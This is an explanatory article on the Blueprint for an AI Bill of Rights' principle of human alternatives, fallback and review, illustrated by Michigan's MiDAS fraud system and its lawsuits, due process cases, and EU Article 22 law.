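# The Right to a Human Alternative and Human Fallback in Automated Decisions

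## What does the Blueprint say about human alternatives and fallback?

A right to a human alternative is a person's claim to have a human, not software alone, decide or review their case. It concerns automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that software makes or substantially shapes, either by following fixed rules or by applying a model that has learned patterns from data. For example, when someone applies for a credit card online, they enter their income and address, the bank's software calculates a score, and the bank can refuse them before any employee has seen the file.

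The fifth and last principle of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) applies this idea across American life, from hospitals to elections. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022 after a year of panels, listening sessions and written comments. The statement that accompanied the release, also titled *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer, 2022), summarizes the five principles. Systems should be safe and effective, and they should not discriminate. People should have protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use data about them. They should know when a system is in use and how it contributes to outcomes that affect them. They should also be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a person who can quickly consider and remedy problems.

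The Blueprint's legal disclaimer describes it as a white paper that does not constitute government policy, creates no enforceable right and requires no agency or company to comply. It is nevertheless meant to apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. It defines "automated system" to include almost any computation that determines an outcome or helps someone decide one, but excludes background infrastructure such as web hosting and data storage. The Office chose this broad definition because simple tools can do the same harm as sophisticated ones, so the Blueprint covers neural networks and also simple formulas, such as one that cuts a disability payment. The appendix lists systems that decide on benefits by themselves and systems that only collate records for the official who decides.

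### Four protections in one principle

The principle combines four protections that apply at different moments, and an applicant for public benefits could need all of them. In a hypothetical case, a woman who has had a stroke applies to her state for home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The application website checks her identity with a face scan, and software then calculates her weekly hours of care.

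An opt-out, or human alternative, is a person's choice, before the decision, to have a human process instead of the automated one. For example, an applicant might file on paper and have a caseworker assess her at home. The Blueprint says that those who run automated systems should tell people clearly that they have this choice, make the human route prompt, and not disadvantage anyone who takes it. As a counter-example, it cites Colorado's unemployment benefits system, which required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. No human option was readily available, and many people could not get benefits.

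Suppose she stays with the website, and the face scan rejects her or the site goes down. She now needs a fallback, a human or manual process that takes over when the automated system fails or makes an error. For example, a clerk could compare her face with her driving licence so that her application can proceed. The Office gave the example of a building manager who opens the door when the card reader breaks. It reasoned that testing cannot prevent every failure, so someone has to be available to handle the cases the designers did not foresee.

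The software then proposes eight hours a week, though her doctor had recommended thirty. The Office named health as a sensitive field, along with criminal justice, employment and education. In these fields it wanted pre-decision human sign-off, meaning that a person considers a high-risk decision before it takes effect. Software may give people information or deliver good news on its own, but it should not directly intervene in matters such as sentencing or medical care until a human has considered the case. The applicant does not have to request this step and may never know that it happened.

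If the eight hours stand, she can still contest them. In human review, a person reconsiders an automated decision after the system has produced it or the affected person has challenged it. In two of the Office's examples, people had no such review. A large corporation's software fired workers who could not appeal, and a fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance in Michigan led the state to withhold wages and seize tax returns from people who had no chance to explain themselves.

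The applicant has to request an opt-out or a review herself, whereas fallback and sign-off depend on arrangements the agency has made in advance. An agency can easily provide one protection and lack another. For example, a paper form doesn't help someone whose online claim the software has already refused, and an appeals office is little use to someone who cannot get past the face scan to make a claim.

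The Office itself distinguished the four less sharply. It used "human consideration" both for review after a decision and for the step before a high-risk one, and it treated appeals as part of the "fallback and escalation process". The document is also inconsistent. The short statement of the principle calls for human consideration of "adverse or high-risk decisions" in sensitive fields, but the longer technical companion, which turns each principle into practical expectations, mentions only high-risk decisions. An ordinary refusal of benefits is adverse, but whether it is high-risk is debatable. Public benefits are also not named in the list of sensitive fields, although the list is expressly incomplete. The home-care applicant has a good claim to sign-off because her case concerns health, but an applicant for unemployment benefit would have to argue that sign-off applies.

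### The tests for review and fallback

According to the Blueprint, human review and fallback should be proportionate, accessible, convenient, equitable, timely, effective and maintained. The Office listed these seven qualities to rule out review that exists only on paper, such as a telephone line that nobody answers.

Proportionality means that the more control a system has over outcomes, and the more those outcomes matter, the more staff, training and protection against human bias should be provided. Accessibility means that people can find and use the human route, whether in person, on paper or by phone. The Office noted that people who have trouble with the automated system are the most likely to need the human one, so they are the people to test it with. Convenience is judged against the automated route, so an alternative that requires a day's travel to a county office fails if the website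 takes ten minutes.

To meet the equity test, an organisation has to compare the outcomes of the human process with those of the software and make sure that underserved communities can reach the human process. This guards against a review system that works mainly for confident, well-advised applicants. What counts as timely depends on the system. The Office wanted help to come immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs for systems such as voting, access controls, critical parts of health care, and software that can withhold wages or impose an instant financial penalty. A maintained process lasts as long as the automated system does, so an agency should not open a help desk for the launch and close it a year later.

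"Effective" is the most demanding of the seven. It requires that when a reviewer overrules a decision, the new decision be carried out. According to the Office, staff must enter the new decision throughout the system, reverse the effects of the old one, and take steps to prevent the same error from recurring. In the home-care case, a caseworker who raises the award from eight hours to thirty has done only part of the job. If the payment software still holds the old figure, the care provider will still be paid for only eight hours. If the state billed the woman for extra care in the meantime, it has to cancel the bill. And if the software misread the code for her stroke, it has probably misread the same code for other patients.

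One case in the Blueprint shows how a correction can fail even when the mistake is plain. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's and marked her as someone who should not have pain medication. She traced the mix-up herself, but the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. The doctors were available and had an explanation of the error, but they lacked the confidence or the authority to act on it.

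None of the seven tests sets a numerical threshold, such as a limit in days, a staffing ratio or a measure of how much extra burden is unreasonable. The Office intended the expectations as a basis for later standards in particular sectors, which is a fair reason to leave numbers out of a document that covers both voting and hospital care. Without them, though, an agency and an applicant could disagree about whether a six-week wait passes the same test.

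### Training, automation bias and reporting

The doctors in the hospital case were afraid to contradict the software, but a reviewer may also believe it. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. A caseworker who sees "eight hours" on the screen before opening the file may read the medical notes as consistent with eight and pass over the line about repeated falls. The Office used the term without defining it, though participants in its criminal justice panel had described something similar, warning that people tend to defer to automated systems that may be inaccurate.

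The Blueprint said that everyone who administers a system, works with it or interprets its output should be trained, with regular refreshers, to understand what the output means given the system's purpose and to reduce automation bias. It cited no evidence that such training works. It also asked organisations to keep assessing the human part of the process, and to give a governing body the power to change it, because adding people can make results better or worse. A reviewer may override sound recommendations, or override recommendations for some groups more than others. The Blueprint accepted that people make mistakes and that a human alternative "will not always have the right answer". It defended human alternatives as a check on the power and validity of automated systems, which is a more modest claim than saying that humans decide better.

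Outsiders can judge whether the check works only if organisations publish figures. The Office asked for regular public reports, in plain and machine-readable form, on the number and type of requests for review, which fallbacks staff used, how often people had to ask again, and the mean and maximum wait. The maximum matters because a mean can hide a long delay. If an organisation answers 99 requests in one day each and the hundredth in 200 days, its mean wait is about three days. The reports should also include aggregate statistics on who chooses the human route. If older applicants or applicants with disabilities choose it far more often than others, the automated route may well be failing them.

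The detailed list leaves out the share of reviews that changed the decision. The general call to report on "outcomes" and "effectiveness" could cover it, but an organisation could publish every item the Office listed without revealing whether its reviewers ever disagree with the software. Organisations may also withhold reports from the public for reasons of intellectual property, law enforcement or national security, but they should then give the information to oversight bodies.

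### "Where appropriate"

The opt-out, which would let people avoid the software altogether, is the weakest of these protections because it applies only "where appropriate." Access to a person who can review a decision or step in after a failure carries no such condition, though the amount of help may vary with the stakes.

The Blueprint partly defines when a human alternative is appropriate. It says this depends on reasonable expectations in the context, with a focus on broad accessibility and on protecting the public from especially harmful impacts. Under this test, a person whose disability prevents her from using a face scan has a strong claim to another option, which the law may already require as a reasonable accommodation. Other cases have no clear answer. An employer with 5,000 applications for one post might say that no candidate can reasonably expect a human to read every CV, and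 a candidate might reply that job applicants have always expected this.

Expectations also change over time. Claimants expected a clerk when clerks handled every benefits claim, but if software handles nearly all claims for ten years, fewer people will expect one. An opt-out based on expectations will therefore cover fewer cases as automation spreads. Concern for accessibility and harmful impacts favours keeping the opt-out, but the Office did not say which consideration should prevail or who decides. Without a regulator, the organisation that runs the system decides, and it would also have to pay for the alternative. Participants in the panels on social welfare and equal opportunity had asked for ways to opt out and use a human process, and the published summaries of those panels do not attach such a qualifier to the request.

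The Blueprint allows exceptions to all five principles where existing law, the practicalities of a particular use or competing public interests require them. It states that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence work, and that law enforcement may need to protect civil rights through "alternate mechanisms". These exceptions are in tension with the fifth principle, which lists criminal justice first among the sensitive fields. Under that principle, a judge should consider the case before an algorithm affects a sentence, but the police force that used facial recognition to identify the suspect may have grounds to depart from it.

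Critics objected to the Blueprint's exceptions for law enforcement and national security. *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint*, published by the Washington research institute Brookings, called the treatment of law enforcement perhaps the document's greatest limitation, because false matches can lead to wrongful arrest and the people involved have little recourse. It counted airport security and border officers among the exempt users of AI. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, welcomed the Blueprint but asked for no loopholes or carve-outs, because it considered the harms in policing and national security well documented and more severe for marginalised groups. The argument for the exceptions is that some investigations depend on secrecy, and that telling a suspect a system has flagged him, and offering him an alternative, could expose sources and methods. This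 justifies withholding notice during an investigation, but is a much weaker reason to withhold review once an arrest has made the matter public.

### The models it cites

The Office argued that much of this already exists. Call centres let callers dial zero for an operator. Staff supervise the automated identity gates at airports and borders and can help travellers whom the gates misidentify. Benefits agencies that have moved online have generally kept their paper and telephone options. These examples show that organisations can combine software with people at large scale, but they are weaker evidence that people can get a wrong decision corrected, because an operator who answers the phone may have no power to change what the computer decided.

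Ballot curing comes closer to the full idea. People who vote by post sign the outer envelope, and election officials compare the signature with one on file. According to Bipartisan Policy Center's *The Low Down on Ballot Curing*, curing lets a voter fix a missing or mismatched signature before officials discard the ballot, without changing any vote on it. In many places software makes the first comparison. The Office says this software is less likely to work correctly for voters who have disabilities, have short or hyphenated names, or have changed their names. When the software flags a signature, an official looks at it, and if doubt remains, the voter supplies a new signature or other proof. The Office counted at least 24 states with ballot curing laws in 2022 and noted that some federal courts had found that the Constitution required them. By July 2026, Movement Advancement Project's *Ballot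 & Signature Cure Availability* listed 32 states and the District of Columbia.

Results from two states show that how well a ballot-curing process works depends heavily on its design. *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 24 million ballots from the primary and general elections of 2020 to 2024. Officials challenged 373,868 of them, or 1.6 per cent, over a missing or mismatched signature. Voters cured roughly 60 per cent of those, leaving about 150,000 uncounted. Some of these may have been invalid, but a large share of the problems went uncorrected even though every voter with a challenged ballot was due a letter and a chance to respond.

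Each Pennsylvania county chooses its own procedure for handling faulty mail ballots, which allowed researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to compare them. Walker (2026) reported their findings for the 2024 election in *New study finds that ballot curing helps more mail ballots get counted*. Voters who learned of a disqualifying error before Election Day were 25 percentage points more likely to have their vote counted. The gain was also 25 points where counties automatically returned or replaced the faulty ballot so that the voter could correct it by mail. The state's tracking system sends warnings by email, but about a fifth of those who requested a mail ballot for the 2026 primary had given no email address. Many of the errors, such as a missing secrecy envelope, have nothing to do with software, but the findings are still relevant to the tests of timeliness and convenience. They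 suggest that early notice and an easy way to correct errors save votes that would be lost if voters had only the right to appear at a county office.

The remaining model is the health insurance navigator, a trained helper who guides people through the online forms of the federal insurance marketplace. The Office pointed to new funding that would train and certify more than 1,500 navigators for 2022. Navigators make an automated system usable for people who would otherwise give up, but the description the Office quoted includes no power to overturn an eligibility decision.

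Funding for navigators has also proved easy to cut. In February 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2025) announced that it would reduce this funding from $98 million to $10 million a year. It reasoned that navigators had enrolled only 92,000 people through the marketplace for the 2024 plan year, 0.6 per cent of the total, at $1,061 each, compared with $211 each for 2019. Axios' *Trump administration slashes ACA navigator funding* (2025) reported that navigators had also helped over 290,000 other people sign up for Medicaid or for the Children's Health Insurance Program, its counterpart for children. Spread over both groups, $98 million comes to roughly $260 a person, though the 2019 cost would also be lower on that basis. The website stayed in use while the human help around it shrank, which is what the "maintained" test was meant to prevent. UW–Madison Extension's *Funding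 Reductions to Covering Wisconsin’s Navigator Program* reported that federal money for Wisconsin's programme fell from $3.2 million to $320,000, and that the programme expected to have 20 navigators for all 72 counties, down from 41.

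## What protection did people have before the Blueprint?

Before 2022, no general law in the United States gave people a right to a human decision. The Constitution required government agencies to give notice and a chance to be heard before they took someone's property, and a few statutes gave people narrower rights against lenders, employers and other private firms. In Michigan's unemployment fraud system, one of the Blueprint's examples, people had rights of appeal but could still lose money before anyone looked at their case.

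### How the Michigan system found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money when it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor had found it may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for over three years.

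MiDAS compared records and applied fixed rules that the agency and its contractors had programmed. The fullest account of those rules is Judge Alice Batchelder's partial dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when the software found a mismatch between a person's benefits and their reported wages. Wages were reported as quarterly totals, so the software divided each total by thirteen and counted the result as the person's earnings for every week of the quarter. In Batchelder's example, a woman draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would credit her with $100 for every week of the quarter, including the January weeks when she earned nothing, and treat her January benefits as improper.

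The software then sent a questionnaire, which did not contain the word "fraud". The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information. The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers, none of which was that they had met the conditions. The software recorded fraud for anyone who ticked "I needed the money" or who answered that someone else had filed or certified the claim, even if they had denied giving false information. Four of the other answers led to a finding of overpayment by mistake. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process. The software also recorded fraud for anyone who did not reply within ten days, and the US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic findings resulted from people not replying in time.

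A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times their value and interest of 1 per cent a month. Batchelder calculated that $400 of benefits from four years earlier would become a debt of $3,232.

Many people never learned that they had been accused. MiDAS searched back six years, so it flagged people who had long since found work and moved house, and it sent letters to their old addresses. Thousands came back as undeliverable, and the agency did not follow them up. Other people got an email telling them to check an online account they no longer used. After a finding, the software sent three letters in separate envelopes, none of which mentioned the others, and the person had 30 days to protest. The state's auditor found that over 90 per cent of calls to the telephone number given in the letters went unanswered. People who did get a hearing arrived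 without knowing the case against them, because they could not consult MiDAS and the agency kept no paper copies.

If nobody protested, the finding became final and the agency could collect the debt from the person's tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo discovered her debt of $34,475 on a credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Michelle Davison learned of hers when the agency intercepted her federal tax refund, about 18 months after the finding. Carr describes others who lost their homes to foreclosure and still fail credit checks.

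The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The following month, a Labor Department official warned the agency that a finding of fraud "may not be made by an automated system", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency's director replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. In November the department formally concluded that the practice had broken federal rules. On the department's reading, claimants in this one programme already had a right to a human decision on fraud, but the department said so only after the system had run for nearly two years.

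### How often the findings were wrong

The most often quoted error rate is 93 per cent, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the numbers behind it. The agency and the Labor Department re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found that 20,965 were not fraud. An earlier review had a similar result. Staff took back cases that were waiting for a judge, reviewed 7,328 of them and upheld 8 per cent, according to FOX 17's *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015).

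The agency's review of every fraud case from October 2013 to August 2015 produced a lower figure (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Staff reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and staff reversed 85 per cent of them. The other 22,589 had started with the computer and then gone to an investigator, and staff reversed 44 per cent of those. In total, staff reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 per cent.

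The gap between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that the investigators prevented some errors, although the cases they received may have differed from the rest. Even with a person involved, the error rate was 44 per cent, so a human step alone did not make the findings reliable.

Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed had been overpaid but had not intended to defraud anyone. Others had been victims of the wage averaging. The 93 per cent figure therefore does not mean that 93 per cent of those accused owed nothing. The distinction between mistake and fraud still mattered, because a person overpaid $400 by mistake did not owe the $1,600 penalty.

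Accounts also differ on how many people were affected. Carr says about 40,000 were wrongly accused. The agency counted 49,910 people accused of fraud, some in several cases, a total that includes people whose fraud findings it upheld. It said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### How the lawsuits ended

The first federal suit ended in an agreement in 2017. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement codified the practices the agency had adopted after it stopped making automatic fraud findings.

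Cahoo and four others sued agency officials and the contractors who had worked on MiDAS. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit allowed their due process claim to go ahead. At that stage the court had to assume that the complaint's allegations were true, including that people lost their benefits as soon as the software found fraud. The officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right. The court refused it because earlier cases had plainly established a right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits.

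Four years later the same court granted immunity to the two supervisors who remained in the case. By then the trial judge had declined to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, partly because the court would have to establish whether each person had received notice. The evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had not lost current benefits, and that the agency had sent them notices and offered an appeal months or years before taking their money. The Sixth Circuit found no earlier case that clearly made this unlawful. Batchelder disagreed, arguing that the injury happened when the software found fraud and imposed the penalties, and that a jury should have decided whether the questionnaire gave fair warning.

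The majority accepted that MiDAS was hard to defend as policy, and said it made no sense to let a program find fraud when fraud depends on a person's intent. But it would have reached the same result if employees had carried out every step, including sending the same bad questionnaires, adding, "Technology has nothing to do with it." Due process, as the court applied it, concerns notice, hearings and timing.

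Muyskens (2024) reported in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* that the suit against the contractors ended in January 2024. The four claimants accepted $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*, and the contractors' lawyers maintained that their clients would have won at trial.

Claimants did better in the state courts, where they sued the agency itself. One claimant, Grant Bauserman, had followed the required process. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910, and he protested on time through its website. The protest went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency. In June 2015, before anyone had resolved the protest, the agency took his tax refund. In September it decided that he had been eligible all along, declared its findings void and later returned his money.

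In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that people could sue the state for money when it violated their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already existed. Two dissenters argued that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third, Justice Elizabeth Clement, objected that the plaintiffs had not asked the court to replace the test lower courts had been using, and she would have refused damages under that test. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped.

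About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), or an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. So few people qualified because of a time limit. The court ruled in 2019 that the class could include only people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

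The agency was later sued again, this time over when it collected overpayments. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a settlement that offered reimbursement to workers who had repaid pandemic-era benefits before the agency resolved their protests and appeals. Ending automatic fraud findings had not ensured that the agency would complete a review before collecting.

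### Which safeguard would have prevented which harm?

Requiring an employee to approve each finding before it was issued would have helped the people who never answered the questionnaire. The reviewer could have asked the employer which weeks the person had worked, and could have seen that an unanswered letter is no evidence of intent. Judging by the 44 per cent reversal rate, the reviewer would have needed the time and authority to do this properly.

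People already had a formal right to human review. A claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. Yet the agency's figures show only 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal, about one in fourteen of the total. The right expired 30 days after a letter that most people had not read, so they could not use it. Bauserman did use it and still lost his refund for months. In his case, review would have prevented the harm only if a protest had automatically stopped collection.

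The agency had no human fallback when its automated notices failed. If a letter came back, a clerk could have looked for a newer address, and the agency could have stopped the 30-day clock until it reached the person. Staff answering the phone could have explained the accusation to people who did receive the letter. Such a fallback might have prevented the seizure of Davison's refund.

An opt-out would have done little in Michigan. People cannot opt out of a check on their old records that they do not know about, and an agency could hardly let claimants opt out of fraud detection. An opt-out would have worked much better in Colorado, where an applicant without the required smartphone could have shown identity documents to a clerk instead.

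### What due process requires of an automated benefit cut

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments in New York City. The city gave people a full hearing only after it had stopped their payments. The Court held that a hearing had to come before payments stopped, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. Recipients were entitled to notice with reasons, a chance to present evidence orally and question adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing.

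Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend this to Social Security disability benefits. George Eldridge had lost his payments after officials reviewed his medical file, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court reasoned that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, that the evidence was mostly medical reports, and that Eldridge could respond in writing before the payments stopped, have a full hearing afterwards, and receive back pay if he won.

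To reach this result, the Court weighed three factors, which judges still use:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive people of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The result depends heavily on the setting. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a challenge to the government's No Fly List, a federal appeals panel weighed these factors and found the existing procedures sufficient.

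Suppose the stroke patient from the earlier example has been getting thirty hours of home care a week, and the state's new software cuts this to eight. Her private interest is strong because without help she may fall or miss her medication. The state also cannot make up for missed care later, as it could with Eldridge's missed cheques.

The second factor requires an estimate of error across typical cases. Suppose the software cuts the hours of 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. Having a caseworker read each file beforehand would be very valuable if the caseworker caught 150 of the errors, but worth little if the caseworker nearly always agreed with the software and caught only ten, even though the software is equally inaccurate in both cases. A cheaper safeguard might work better. A notice listing the medical codes behind the new figure would let the patient see that the code for her stroke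 was wrong.

Even the error rate can be disputed. In *Mathews*, the parties' figures for how often officials' decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of those appealed at a late stage. The low figure counts every unappealed decision as correct, which would have been badly misleading in Michigan, where most of the unappealed findings were wrong.

The government has an interest in avoiding the cost of staff time and of continuing care for the 800 people whose hours the software cut correctly. Weighing all this, a court would probably require a notice with reasons and a chance to contest the cut before it took effect. Medicaid rules already provide part of this protection, since the state must generally continue the care if the patient requests a hearing before the date of the cut. But a court could well conclude that notice and a chance to contest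 the cut were enough, and that no person had to examine each case before the software issued its notice. Under the doctrine, she would then have to request a hearing to get the human decision that the Blueprint's sign-off would give her without a request.

The Colorado applicants were in a weaker position. The Supreme Court has never decided whether an applicant for a benefit has a property interest in it. Federal law guarantees a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim is denied, but a person who cannot complete the identity check may have no denial to appeal.

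### What private firms owed people

Due process rarely helps against a company, because the Constitution restrains governments. Courts treat a private firm as part of the state only in limited circumstances, such as when the firm acts jointly with officials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected the MiDAS contractors' argument that they were not state actors. A business that makes decisions about its own customers or workers is usually not a state actor.

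The Blueprint gives the example of a "large corporation" whose software fired workers. It does not name the company, but its footnote cites a 2021 Bloomberg article about Amazon, which described contract delivery drivers who lost their work by automated email. Most employment in the United States is "at will", meaning an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, and independent contractors generally have even less protection. If a manager could have dismissed a driver without a hearing, using software to do it did not oblige the company to provide one.

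Private-sector law protected people in particular situations. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a company that refuses someone because of a credit or background report must tell them and name the agency that supplied the report. The person can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The agency generally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete what it cannot verify. An employer must give the applicant the report before acting on it, so that the applicant can point out mistakes.

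The Equal Credit Opportunity Act normally requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and to either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

When a bank refuses an online credit card application before any employee sees it, the bank's notice might give an unpaid debt as the main reason. If the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can have it removed from the credit report. But the bank does not have to reconsider the application, and the same software may decide a new one. Neither law guarantees that a person will judge the dispute on its merits. The laws let people correct the data and learn the reasons, which can be more useful than a hurried human review. They offer no remedy to someone whose data is accurate but whose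 situation is unusual.

Disability law comes closer to an opt-out. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires public agencies, employers and many businesses to make reasonable changes for disabled people, unless the change would be unduly burdensome. This would help a blind applicant who could not line up her face with a phone camera, but not a sighted applicant who could not afford a smartphone, even though the face check would exclude both.

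### Europe's restriction on solely automated decisions

The European Union did have a general rule. Its 1995 data protection directive contained an early version, which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22 applies to companies as well as public authorities. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

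Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not apply if an employee makes the final decision, even when the employee relies on a computer's recommendation. European regulators have tried to prevent evasion by requiring meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the result, so an employee who routinely approves whatever the software proposes does not count. An outsider will find it hard to tell meaningful involvement from routine approval. Under such a rule, the 40,195 findings that MiDAS made alone would have counted as solely automated, while the classification of the 22,589 that went to an investigator would have been open to dispute.

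The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a credit score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrecy and gave only general information. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would be answerable for the score, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender would not know how the score had been calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not object.

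The ruling left open how strongly a lender must rely on a score to be covered. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score clearly is, but one that weighs the score among other factors may not be. Applicants usually cannot tell which kind of bank they are dealing with.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new text would set out when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Regulators had read "necessary" strictly, so a lender that could reasonably have used staff would struggle to justify using software alone. The Commission presented the change as a clarification, but it would remove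 that objection and make it easier for companies to automate the first decision. People could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments to become law.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but sets tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive information such as health data. Organisations must tell people about such a decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

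## Why should a person be entitled to a human decision or review?

The case for a legal right to a human decision, and not only to notice, reasons and a hearing, depends on what a person adds that software cannot. In *From digital rights to international human rights*, Shany traces this right from a 1978 French law to Chinese legislation, an African Union treaty and the Blueprint. Lawmakers have defended it on the grounds that automated decisions may be arbitrary or discriminatory, that nobody may be accountable for them, and that the people affected have no part in making them. They also object that machines lack empathy and judge people by their "data shadows".

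Shany thinks the right to a human decision or review is well on its way to becoming a universal human right, although its form varies. Some versions ban certain automated decisions, some let people opt out, and others only let them appeal. Abrusci and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, in *AI: we may not need a new human right*, argue that existing laws may be enough. The spread of laws granting the right shows that governments like the idea, but it doesn't show which reasons for it are sound.

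These reasons are all persuasive against a system as bad as Michigan's, but a system that outperforms the officials it replaces is a harder test. Suppose a state makes 1,000 home-care awards a month. Its caseworkers used to get 100 of them wrong, and their mistakes fell most heavily on applicants who spoke little English. New software gets 50 wrong, spread evenly across groups. The stroke patient is one of the 50, because the software misread her medical code and cut her care from thirty hours to eight.

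### Noticing what the data omit

The argument from accuracy is that human review will correct errors that software cannot. Software uses only the data it receives, which may omit or misstate something important. A person who listens to the applicant can learn the missing fact.

The law professor Aziz Huq is the leading critic of the right. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq warns against generalising from her case, because reviewers also change decisions that were right. He judges review by the total number of errors after it.

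That total depends on who appeals. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients ask for a review, and reviewers, like the old caseworkers, get one case in ten wrong. If the 200 are a random group, about ten have a wrong award and 190 a right one. Reviewers will correct nine of the wrong awards and wrongly change 19 of the right ones, so total errors rise from 50 to 60. But if patients can tell when something is wrong, the 200 might include 40 of the wrong awards. Reviewers will then correct 36 and wrongly change 16, and total errors fall to 30. On these assumptions, review reduces errors whenever the share of wrong decisions among the appeals is higher than the reviewers' own error rate, even if the reviewers are less accurate than the software.

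Huq doubts that appeals are so well targeted. He expects wealth, class and knowledge of the system to determine who appeals, so reviewers face a mix of honest and dishonest claims they cannot easily tell apart. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest their children's low but correct grades and persuade fallible humans to raise them.

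Huq's main evidence comes from criminal sentencing. He treats the federal sentencing guidelines as a simple algorithm, which the Supreme Court made advisory instead of binding in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is good evidence against giving officials discretion over every case, but weaker evidence against appeals, where the person affected brings a specific correction.

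He also argues that new facts are often irrelevant because the law already specifies which facts count. A driver cannot escape a 50 mph limit by proving that the road was empty. But the stroke patient is disputing a fact that does count under the rules. Huq accepts that flawed records are a real problem, but he would rather correct the data for everyone and fears that correcting cases one at a time will delay this. Yet an agency can learn from complaints that its data need correcting, and Huq himself allows that individual reviews may help reveal systemic faults.

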